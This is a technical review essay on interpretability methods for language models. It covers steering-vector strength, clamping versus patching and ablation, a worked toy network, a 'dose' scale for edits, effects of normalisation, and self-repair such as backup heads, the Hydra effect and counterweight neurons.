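In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out what should happen as a researcher adds more and more of a steering vector. They began with a simplified model that has no layers after the edit, only the output matrix. Adding $\alpha v$ then raises each token's logit at a constant rate $m_z$, and the token's probability becomes

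$$p_z(\alpha) = \frac{p_z(0)\,e^{\alpha m_z}}{\sum_{z'} p_{z'}(0)\,e^{\alpha m_{z'}}}$$

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_z(\alpha) = m_z - \bar m(\alpha)$$

where $\bar m(\alpha)$ is the average rate over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token becomes more likely only while its own rate is above this average. The average keeps rising, because the edit moves probability towards the tokens with the highest rates. Most tokens therefore gain probability at first and lose it later, and only the tokens with the highest rate of all keep gaining.

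For example, suppose a model's vocabulary has only three words, "the", "bridge" and "Golden", and a "bridge" vector raises their logits at rates of 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

| Strength | "the" | "bridge" | "Golden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 97.8% |

The probability of "bridge" peaks at a strength of about 2.25. Someone who tested only a strength of 6 would see the probability fall from 9% to 2.2% and might conclude that the vector suppresses the word.

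In a real transformer, the layers after the edit normalise the residual stream, so a large enough steering vector outweighs everything else in it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that at very large strengths the logits depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt. An experiment at such strengths shows which words the vector points towards in the output matrix, but almost nothing about how the network normally uses the component when reading text.

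These predictions were tested on 11 language models and 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. The probabilities of individual words rose and fell as predicted. At a strength of 200 (a shift of 400 on the $\kappa$ scale), the most likely next words for "joy" included "happiness" and "laughter", but those for "lying" included both "thieves" and "truth". The share of replies that expressed the concept, as judged by another language model, mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The exceptions occurred when punctuation became the most likely next token and the replies degenerated.

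Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. The theory predicts that, at small strengths, the loss rises with the square of the strength, so doubling a weak edit quadruples the increase in loss. The measured losses followed this pattern near zero strength and levelled off at large strengths, where the output no longer depended on the text.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, measured the trade-off in generated replies. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the target concept, for fluency and for following the instruction, and they combined the last two scores into a quality score. They tried 12 steering strengths on a version of Pythia-2.8B they had trained for conversation. Adding a steering vector brought out the concept almost as strongly as their own method, which builds steering into a model's training, but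 only at strengths where reply quality had collapsed.

The best strength also differs between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested function vectors, which are sums of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding the vector to a prompt without examples is supposed to make the model perform the task. With the usual settings, the vector recovered at least 90% of the accuracy achieved with five written examples in only 20% of model-task combinations. A search over layers, numbers of heads and eight strengths from 0.5 to 64 raised that share to 52%.

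So when an edit fails at one strength, the strength may be wrong rather than the choice of component. But the search also makes success less informative. For a model with 32 layers, it covers up to 2,048 settings, and Da Silva and colleagues deliberately kept the best result to give the method its best chance of working. A researcher who searches this widely should expect some settings to work by luck, and needs to confirm the chosen setting on new examples.

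### From "it can cause X" to "it represents X"

Producing X by driving a component to an extreme value is not enough to show that the component represents X. For example, if clamping a feature makes a model talk about bridges, "bridge feature" may be the right label, but it implies several things that the clamp did not test.

Clamping a feature can't provide evidence that it is normally active when the text is about bridges, because the clamp replaces whatever normally sets the feature's value. If two neurons in the same layer have identical output vectors, but one fires on descriptions of bridges and the other never fires, clamping either of them to 40 gives exactly the same output. Templeton and colleagues' evidence that their feature recognises the Golden Gate Bridge came from recording its activity on ordinary text and images, before anyone clamped it.

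The label also suggests that this component's connection with bridges is special, though many other components might share it. Stoehr and colleagues point out that an effective edit is not enough to show where a behaviour is located, because edits elsewhere may work equally well. When they learned steering vectors several times for the same task, the vectors pointed in different directions, although the places where they changed the activations most were more consistent. Each vector changed the answer as intended, so changing the answer is not enough to identify a single direction that represents it. Wang and Veitch's successful edits at randomly chosen heads raise the same problem for components.

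Finally, the inference assumes that an extreme value has the same effect as ordinary values, only larger. The three-word example shows how this can fail even when no layers follow the edit. In a real network, an extreme value may also activate a dormant pathway, a computation that ordinary inputs never trigger.

It therefore helps to distinguish a component's capacity, which is what it can make the network do when someone sets its value, from its normal role, which is what its own values contribute on the inputs the network receives. To establish the role, a researcher has to find out when the component is active and then change it within its natural range on those inputs, for example by patching or mean ablation. A component can have a large capacity but a negligible role if it rarely takes values that have much effect.

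A successful clamp can still be good evidence about a component's downstream effect, that is, what later layers do with the direction it writes. Most ways of breaking a language model produce repetition or nonsense, and very few produce fluent remarks about one particular bridge. Accidental damage is a poor explanation if the researcher named the topic in advance, the effect grows smoothly with strength, and a negative push has the opposite effect.

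*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory study of Gemma-2-2B, has controls of this kind. The experimenter ran the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and shifted selected neurons towards their values on a prompt about San Francisco. Shifting the 100 neurons with the largest predicted effects moved the logit difference by 11.06 towards "Sacramento", while shifting random neurons moved it by 0.05. Reversing the shift reversed the effect in all 12 runs. The effect grew until the neurons reached their values on the San Francisco prompt, then levelled off or declined slightly, so pushing them beyond the range they take on real prompts did not strengthen it.

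Predictability can also depend on the task. Hundia and colleagues tested whether an activation's position on the $\kappa$ scale predicts whether steering will succeed on that example. It did for multiple-choice questions about behaviours where the two groups of training texts were well separated. In open-ended writing, the predictions were inconsistent across behaviours and models. A regular response in a one-word test is therefore weak evidence that the same direction affects whole replies regularly.

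### Plateaus, reversals and saturation

Experiments on GPT-2 small suggest that a network's output does not change in proportion to the size of an edit, so dividing the effect of an edit at ten times a component's natural maximum by ten may not give the effect at the maximum. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim rotated the residual stream near the start of the network in random directions, keeping its length constant. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and then it changed quickly. When the rotation started from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately.

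One explanation is error correction. If features are in superposition, each adds a little noise to the others, so later layers would benefit from ignoring small disturbances. Heimersheim cautions that the result may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely away from its usual activations.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, measured where the plateau ends. They moved 1,000 real activations in small steps towards other real activations, about 40 units away on average, and measured how the state after the final layer changed. It changed most sharply after 20.6 units on average, about halfway. When they moved the activations towards random points instead, the sharpest change came after 26.2 units.

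This is a reason to use fairly large edits, since a small edit to a component may have no effect even if the network relies on that component. But in these experiments, the sudden change came well before the activation had moved as far as the distance between the activations for two ordinary texts, so an extreme value wasn't necessary to leave the plateau.

The artificial activations matched real ones in their averages and correlations, yet the network responded to them differently. Giglemiani and colleagues built more realistic activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder, but these also had weaker plateaus than real activations. Clamping a feature creates a similar kind of state, so keeping the feature below its recorded maximum does not guarantee a normal response.

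The effect of an edit can reverse as the edit gets larger. The Gemma study looked at neuron 3428 in layer 18 on the Dallas prompt, measuring the logit of the right answer, "Austin", minus that of "the". Raising the neuron's activation by 0.25 to 2 increased the difference slightly, by about 0.1 to 0.15. Large changes in either direction sharply reduced it, and so did ablation. Testing only large changes would have missed the range in which the neuron helps. The effect of ablation also depended on which token "Austin" was compared with. Ablation reduced the lead of "Austin" over "Dallas" but increased its lead over "Sacramento". These results come from one neuron and one prompt, so they show that reversals happen but not how common they are.

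An edit beyond the natural range may also fail to distinguish between rival explanations. In a test on a toy network, two small subcircuits matched the full network's behaviour equally well. When the experimenter wrote ordinary values into the neurons that a subcircuit shared with the full network, one subcircuit predicted the response slightly better. With extreme values, most candidate subcircuits passed the test, probably because the neurons used the tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs. For example, tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(30) is 1.000.

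Neurons outside the subcircuits gave the opposite result. Setting them to ordinary values hardly affected the behaviour, so both subcircuits passed, but setting them to extreme values made every candidate fail. The failures could mean that the subcircuits were incomplete, or equally that almost any neuron with a path to the output can disrupt a behaviour if its value is extreme enough. In the second case, the failures reveal a capacity that the network doesn't normally use.

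### Editing only within a range

Haider and colleagues used a neuron's natural range to decide when to edit it, rather than forcing it outside that range. They found that a neuron often responds to different topics at different strengths, with its activations for each topic forming a roughly bell-shaped distribution that only partly overlaps the others. Zeroing the neuron every time removes its response to all of these topics, so their method, NeuronLens, zeroes it only when its activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the topic they want to erase.

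The test used a version of GPT-2 trained to sort news stories into four topics, and edited the half of the neurons in the second-to-last layer that were most active for the target topic. Accuracy on that topic fell nearly to zero with both methods, dropping 87 points with ordinary zeroing and 85 with the range-limited version. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 15.5 points with ordinary zeroing and 6.3 with the range limit. On a dataset with 14 categories, accuracy on the other categories fell by 15.4 points with ordinary zeroing and 1.5 with the range limit.

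We would expect some improvement even if the ranges meant nothing, because the range-limited edit changes fewer activations when the story is about another topic. Zeroing the same number of activations at random would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right range. The range limit also sometimes increased the harm to other topics. In the news test, the model's average confidence in the right answer for those topics fell by 22.3 points with the range limit, compared with 16.3 without it. For one of the four target topics, the range limit did more harm to the others on both measures. In Llama-3.2-3B, which had no special training for the task, the range-limited edit still lowered accuracy on the other topics by 48 points, compared with 66 for ordinary zeroing.

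If what a neuron represents depends on how strongly it activates, the effect of clamping it to an extreme value is hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually near 1 for text about sport and near 3 for text about business. A value of 30 is not an especially strong case of business, because the later layers were never trained to treat it as one. They will still produce some output, and it may well be about business, but only tests at ordinary values can show that the neuron distinguishes business from sport.

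## The same component under four kinds of edit

When two edits rank the components of a real network differently, there is no known correct ranking to check them against. An invented network makes the comparison easier, because its formula shows exactly what each component does.

### A network with three components

Suppose a network sorts prompts into two classes, A and B. Its logit difference $D$ is its logit for "A" minus its logit for "B", and three components determine it:

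$$D = g \cdot 2(a-2) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-3)$$

The gate $g$ is 1 if $b$ exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

| Prompt | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 3 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Class B | 1 | 10 | −0.5 | −2 |

The network uses only $a$ to determine a prompt's class. It needs $b$ to keep the gate open, but $b$ is the same on every prompt and so carries no information about the class. The value of $c$ differs between the classes, so a probe could read the class from it, but $c$ never comes near 3, where it would start to affect the output.

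We overwrite one component at a time on a class-A prompt. The means (2, 10 and 0) are averages over equal numbers of prompts from each class. The table shows the change in $D$.

| Component | Set to zero | Set to its mean | Set to its class-B value | Set to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | −6 | −2 | −4 | +34 |
| $b$ | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | +85 |

Patching in the class-B value and mean ablation both single out $a$. Zeroing also picks out $b$, because zeroing $b$ closes the gate and leaves $D$ at 0. A researcher who only zeroed components would probably include $b$ among the parts that distinguish the classes. The massive activations that Sun and colleagues studied are a real case like $b$.

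The extreme edit ranks $c$ first, with two and a half times the effect of $a$, and does not detect $b$. The +85 measures the effect $c$ can have, but $c$ normally plays no role in this network.

The four edits also give four different numbers for $a$. Zeroing it takes $D$ to −4, lower than on any real prompt. On a class-B prompt, $D$ starts at −2, so zeroing $a$ makes the network more confident of the right answer. Zero therefore acts as strong evidence for class B rather than as a neutral value, an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

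Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved a general rule behind the −4 and the −6. If the output is a sum of the components' contributions, patching a component changes the output in proportion to its contrast (the difference between its values on the two prompts), while deleting it changes the output in proportion to its level (its value on the current prompt). Component $a$ has a weight of 2 in the output, so patching it changes the output by 2 × (1 − 3) = −4 and deleting it changes the output by 2 × (0 − 3) = −6.

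Neither effect limits the other. In a small case of Khemais's construction, the output is the sum of two components, each equal to 1 on class-A prompts and −0.5 on class-B prompts. Patching the class-A value of either component into a class-B prompt raises the output from −1 to +0.5 and flips the answer, whereas zeroing either one raises it only to −0.5, so the answer stays correct. Khemais found a component with this pattern in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. Patching it pushed the output past the output's value on the other prompt, yet deleting it left most of the answers correct.

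### Putting the edits on one scale

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat all of these edits as different amounts of the same thing. They define the dose of an edit as

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $v$ is the value the researcher writes, $m$ is the midpoint between the component's values on the two prompts, and $\Delta$ is its value on the contrasting prompt minus its own value. The component's own value is always at +1, the midpoint at 0, and the value on the contrasting prompt at −1. The layout resembles Hundia and colleagues' $\kappa$ scale, but $\lambda$ is specific to one pair of prompts.

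For $a$ on a class-A prompt, $m$ is 2 and $\Delta$ is −2, so the dose is $v - 2$.

| Edit to $a$ | Value written | Dose $\lambda$ | $D$ | Change in $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (own value) | 3 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Patch | 1 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Extreme | 20 | +18 | 36 | +34 |

Every edit changes $D$ by 2 per unit of dose, so their effects differ only because they change $a$ by different amounts. In real models, Ahmad and colleagues found that responses were roughly linear between −1 and +1 but levelled off further out, so researchers can't assume that the same slope holds at +18.

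On a class-B prompt the dose is $2 - v$, which reverses the signs. Zeroing $a$ gives a dose of +2, and setting it to 20 gives −18. Writing the same value on every prompt can make the classes indistinguishable or push both towards the same answer, but it can't make the network answer "B" to class A and "A" to class B. That requires writing a different value for each class, as patching does.

With most ablation methods, the data determine the dose. Zeroing gives a neutral dose only if the midpoint is zero. With mean ablation, the dose depends on the mix of prompts used to compute the mean. If 90% of them were class A, the mean of $a$ would be 2.8. Writing that value on a class-A prompt is a dose of +0.8 and changes $D$ by −0.4. On a class-B prompt, it is a dose of −0.8 and changes $D$ by +3.6. The same ablation would make $a$ look nine times as important on class B as on class A.

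Even a balanced mean can be far from neutral for a given pair of prompts, because the formula divides by the contrast, which may be small. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resampling from a balanced set is equally likely to draw a donor prompt from either class. A donor of the same class gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, and a donor of the other class gives a dose near −1, which is a full swap.

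The scale also shows that setting $a$ and $c$ to the same number was an uneven comparison. The contrast of $c$ is half that of $a$, so setting $c$ to $v$ on a class-A prompt is a dose of $2v$. It starts to affect the output above a dose of +6, and setting it to 20 is a dose of +40. At +18, the dose given to $a$, $c$ would have a value of 9 and would change $D$ by 30, slightly less than the 34 for $a$. When their doses are equal, $c$ ranks first only above +26, but when their raw values are equal, it ranks first at every value above 3.

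### Edits the dose does not describe

The dose is undefined for $b$ because $b$ has no contrast, so the formula divides by zero. A tiny contrast would make the dose misleading. If $b$ were 10.01 on class-A prompts and 9.99 on class-B prompts, zeroing it on a class-A prompt would be a dose of −1,000. That looks like an enormous amount of evidence for class B, but the edit only closed the gate.

The formula also assumes that the value written lies on the line between the component's two values. This is always true for a single neuron, whose activation is one number, but an attention head's output is a vector. Suppose a head writes (3, 4) on one prompt and (1, 4) on the other. The line between them runs along the first coordinate. Along that line, zeroing the head is a dose of −2, the same as for $a$. But zeroing also removes the 4 in the second coordinate, which might be a constant that later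 layers depend on. The output will then reflect both changes, while the dose describes only the change in the first coordinate.

Tasks with more than two possible answers need more than one such line. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the dose of an edit then depends on which direction a later component reads, so the same edit can be a large dose for one component and a small dose for another.

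### How normalisation spreads a large edit

A dose compares an edit with the component's usual values, not with everything else in the residual stream. This second comparison matters because of normalisation. The most common form in recent language models is root-mean-square normalisation:

$$N(r) = \frac{\gamma \odot r}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2/d + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream, $d$ is the number of values in it, $\gamma$ is a learned scale for each value, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from the effects of $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, the division gives every vector the same length. If an edit makes the residual stream longer, the division therefore shrinks everything that was already there.

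Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and a researcher adds a vector of length $\alpha$ at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the new length is $\sqrt{100+\alpha^2}$. Compared with the unedited run, normalisation therefore multiplies the existing content by

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{100+\alpha^2}}$$

| Length of edit $\alpha$ | Existing content multiplied by | Edit's length after normalisation (whole vector = 1) |
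|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Doubling the edit from 50 to 100 barely strengthens the component's signal but halves everything else at that token. At these sizes, increasing a component further mainly weakens the network's other information there.

An edit can therefore have a large effect through a direction that is unrelated to the answer. Suppose the added vector favours neither of two answers and the existing content gives the right one a lead of 5 logits. With $\alpha = 50$, the final normalisation alone cuts the lead to about 1. The researcher would measure an effect of −4 and might conclude that the component works against the right answer.

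If the researcher makes the edit in an earlier layer, every later head and MLP at that token also receives a weaker version of the original content. These layers can't compensate by writing much larger outputs, because normalisation keeps the length of their inputs fixed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this limit to prove that very large edits drown out the prompt.

Deletion can have the opposite effect. If a constant of length 100 sits at right angles to ordinary content of length 10, normalisation shrinks that content to about a tenth of what it would be without the constant. Zeroing the constant therefore also makes the rest of the normalised vector about ten times as large. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that generate video, where amplifying a token's massive activation weakens the contributions of the attention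 and feed-forward blocks at that token, and erasing it strengthens them.

An edit may be extreme for a component but small for the residual stream. When Ahmad and colleagues pushed one or two neurons to doses between −1 and −7, the final normalisation scaled everything else by a factor of 0.89 to 1.16. The typical length of the residual stream varies between layers and models, so the same added vector may be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the length of each edit as a fraction, from 0 to 1, of the activation it changes. Even the strongest of these edits, if it were at right angles to the activation, would leave the existing content at 71% of its normal strength after normalisation.

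### Learning from the disagreement

If researchers understand why zeroing and swapping give different results, they can use the difference as a measurement. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compares the two edits to separate components that carry content for a task from those the network only needs in order to function. The method borrows from Sobol indices, which divide the variation in a model's output among its inputs.

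They edited the output of one attention block or MLP at a time, at the last token of the prompt. One edit replaced it with the same block's output on another prompt from the task, and the other replaced it with zeros. With $Y$ for the original logit difference, they scored each edit by its average squared effect:

$$S_{\mathrm{edit}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Y_{\mathrm{edit}})^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \delta = S_{\mathrm{swap}} - S_{\mathrm{zero}}$$

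$\delta$ is positive when the wrong content does more harm than deletion, and negative when deletion does more harm. A positive value suggests that the block carries information specific to the prompt.

In GPT-2 small, the most striking case was the first-layer MLP on factual prompts. For "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model's first choice was "Yahoo". Swapping in this MLP's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" down to 95th place. Over 500 pairs of prompts, the MLP had the largest swap score of all 24 blocks, 2.31 times its score for zeroing. Three standard methods, including zero ablation, ranked it between 9th and 13th.

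Mean ablation, scored by squared effects, also ranked the MLP first, and so did zeroing, according to the paper's appendix. This gap in rank therefore doesn't show that deletion in general fails to detect the MLP. Some of the gap may come from how the standard methods score an effect. If an edit raises $Y$ on some prompts and lowers it on others, the changes can cancel when they are averaged, unless they are squared first.

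The worked network shows what the sign of $\delta$ can and cannot establish. If the donors come at random from equal numbers of class-A and class-B prompts, the scores are:

| Component | Swap | Zero | $\delta$ | Mean | Swap minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method gets $b$ right, but $\delta$ is even more negative for $a$, the one component that tells the network the class. The theory that Guo and colleagues provide explains why. Under simplifying assumptions,

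$$\delta \approx \frac{C - N}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $C$ is the variance of the component's contribution to the output and $N$ is the square of its average contribution. The contribution of $a$ is $2a$, which is 6 on class-A prompts and 2 on class-B prompts. Its variance is 4 and its squared average is 16, so $\delta$ is (4 − 16)/8 = −1.5. A negative sign means that the constant part is larger than the varying part. The component may still carry a great deal of content.

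A true Sobol index can't exceed 1, so Guo and colleagues treat a higher score as a sign that the edit has pushed the network into an abnormal state, and they exclude the block. This check would exclude $a$, which scores 2.5 for zeroing, and $c$, which would score about 900 if set to 20. But it can miss the same problem when several components have the same function. If two copies of $a$ each contributed $2(a-2)$ to the output, each would score 0.25 for swapping and 0.625 for zeroing. Both scores are below 1, even though $\delta$ is still negative.

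Comparing swapping with mean ablation sorts $a$ and $b$ correctly, and Guo and colleagues used this comparison as a check. The first-layer MLP scored 0.170 for swapping and 0.103 for mean ablation, so the difference was again positive. This is weak confirmation because almost any component whose variation matters would pass if the output responds linearly. A random swap then does twice as much squared damage as mean ablation, as in the example of singular and plural subjects. The positive difference between swapping and zeroing is more informative, because a large constant could have made it negative.

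Varying the donor prompts gives better evidence that the MLP carries content. With donors that differed in both the subject and the relation (what the prompt asks about the subject), the MLP's swap score was 0.214. It fell only to 0.172 when the donor had the same subject, but to 0.081 when it had the same relation. The tenth attention block showed the reverse pattern, with its score falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the donor had the same subject. The MLP's output at the last token therefore seems to reflect mainly the relation, and the attention block's output mainly the subject. Some of the damage does not depend on such content, though. In a separate test, replacing the MLP's output with random noise gave a score of 0.101, more than half of the 0.181 for donors from the same task.

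The components' roles also changed with the task. On indirect object identification, $\delta$ was negative for the first-layer MLP and positive for late attention blocks, including those containing the name movers. So the same MLP can resemble $a$ on one set of prompts and $b$ on another.

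## How the rest of the network responds to an edit

When a researcher ablates a component, every later layer recomputes with the new value, so the measured effect is the damage that remains after those layers have responded. If they offset most of the damage, an important component can look nearly useless. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

To measure it, they compare two quantities. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the right answer, with everything downstream held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the component and let the later layers recompute. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the change in the logit and the change in the direct effect:

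$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit. Ablating the head removes that entire contribution, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has made up for 60% of the loss.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues encountered self-repair while checking their circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The circuit's name mover heads copy the right name to the output and have the largest direct effect in its favour. Yet ablating all of them at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues then searched the ablated network for heads that now acted directly on the output, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

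Before the ablation, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had trained GPT-2 to cope with missing parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

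"The Hydra Effect" reports an experiment that ablated whole attention layers, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts. In most layers, the ablation did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct effect alone would cause, even though it may also disrupt later layers that depend on the ablated one. When attention layer 18 was ablated on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

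The late MLPs responded too. In the intact network, they tend to lower the logit of whichever token has the highest one, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would seem to add only 0.6 when ablated.

It is unclear why a network would use capacity to survive damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favor robustness. But the MLP response may not need a special explanation. If an MLP always suppresses the leading answer in proportion to its lead, it will suppress that answer less whenever the lead shrinks, whatever the cause.

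### Noise, normalisation and neurons that push back

Rushing and Nanda tested for self-repair on ordinary text by ablating single heads in models from several families. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The networks compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but rarely in full, and the amount varied widely across tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens, the right answer's logit rose after the ablation. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

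One cause they found was normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so normalisation scales up everything that is left. Even a small increase in scale matters because it applies to the whole logit. If the right answer has a logit of 15 and the scale rises by 2%, the logit gains 0.3, which offsets much of the loss of a head that contributed 0.5.

In one head of Pythia-160M, the scale rose on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head, in the last layer where only normalisation could respond, sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had been supporting that answer. Across many layers, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap the share on each token between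 0 and 100%.

They also traced the MLP response to particular neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair. On more than 40% of the selected tokens in Llama-7B, the most active of the last layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons involved changed with the prompt, though, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the top ten for more than 16% of the tokens.

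Rushing and Nanda suggest a different explanation for heads that take over a task. Each layer may refine a draft answer contained in its input. If an early head did not copy the name, a later head would detect that the name had not been copied and copy it. In support of this, the backup name movers began to copy names when the experimenters gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. But this explanation can't apply to every head. For example, the network does not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads.

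### Ahmad and colleagues: a graded edit instead of a deletion

Deleting a component allows only a before-and-after comparison, which can't show whether a later component switched on because of the damage or had been responding to the deleted component all along. Ahmad and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by changing a component gradually. Their dose, λ, is +1 at the component's own value, −1 at its value on the contrasting prompt and 0 at the midpoint between them.

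Four models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all trained to follow instructions) judged factual statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. The output measure was the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the right verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens. The analysis included only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

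To choose components, they searched the weights for neurons and other directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "lie" or "illusion". One neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models strongly supported the right verdict. Setting these core neurons to their values on the partner statement removed 52.7 to 56.6% of the total margin. This swap also inserts evidence for the wrong verdict, so setting the core neurons to their midpoints would presumably remove only about half as much.

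They then measured how each later component's contribution depended on the core:

1. Run a statement with the core held at dose λ, and record the verdict margin.
2. Run the partner statement with its core also at dose λ, and save the later component's activation.
3. Repeat the first run, core still at λ, but write the saved activation into the later component.
4. Subtract the new margin from the one in step 1. A positive result means that the component supported the right verdict at that dose, and a negative result means that it opposed it.

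Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, the results lay close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of component $r$. The intercept $\mathrm{own}_r$ is its contribution at λ = 0, where the core is identical on both statements, so this contribution must come from sources other than the core. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the component responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if its slope is negative, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if its slope is positive.

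The strongest counterweight in Qwen had a slope of −1.16. According to the fitted line, it lowered the margin by 2.95 logits with the core untouched, 1.79 with the core at its midpoint and 0.63 after a full swap. A researcher who set the core to its midpoint would record 1.16 logits of compensation from this neuron, even though it was still lowering the right answer's margin.

In their explanation of self-repair, the counterweight opposes the core in the intact network, and ablating the core weakens that opposition. On this account, no component has to detect the damage or take over the core's function.

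### How good the evidence for a fixed response is

Of the 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The statistical test covered only the slope, so the 68 responses may not have been linear.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the shape of the response by fitting lines to the components' contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measuring the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model, with a typical error of about 9% of a component's range. A slight curve through the same three points predicted the new measurements better, so the evidence is stronger for a gradual response than for an exactly straight one.

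A gradual response is evidence against the idea that a component stays at rest until the core fails and then switches on. However, the fitted points are averages over hundreds of statements, and an average could rise smoothly even if the component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement. Ruling this out would require the responses to individual statements.

The responses level off beyond λ = −1. At λ = −7, the line for the Qwen neuron predicts a contribution of +6.3, but the measured values were +4.1 on true statements and +4.7 on false ones. The neuron did support the original verdict at this value of λ, so a large enough edit can make a counterweight look like a backup.

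Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the size of the slopes from the weights. The more closely a component's input weights aligned with what the core writes, the steeper its slope tended to be (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). But the alignment predicted the component's effect in the intact network about equally well, so the relationship may not be specific to compensation. The models showed the same responses before instruction training, which suggests that the responses arise in pretraining.

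Ahmad and colleagues then returned to GPT-2 small and used two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the law, all as counterweights, including five of the backup name movers. A head that normally writes against the right name had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Most of the compensation in this experiment therefore came from that head suppressing the answer less, and only a small part came from heads that supplied the answer.

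### What this leaves of the earlier view

Rushing and Nanda had already found neurons that counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. Ahmad and colleagues add evidence that this response is gradual, is present before the edit and extends to earlier layers. They also offer an explanation for the noise in self-repair. Zeroing or resampling makes an edit of a different size on each prompt, so even a component that responds in fixed proportion to the edit will respond by different amounts. They leave open whether this accounts for self-repair outside the two tasks they studied, so it has not yet been shown to explain the variation on ordinary text.

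Their results on normalisation don't contradict the earlier 30%, though they may seem to. For three of the models, they calculated that normalisation could account for at most 4.5% of the change in a prominent counterweight's contribution, and in half of the cases it would have changed the contribution in the opposite direction. Rescaling also can't turn opposition into support, because it multiplies a contribution by a positive number.

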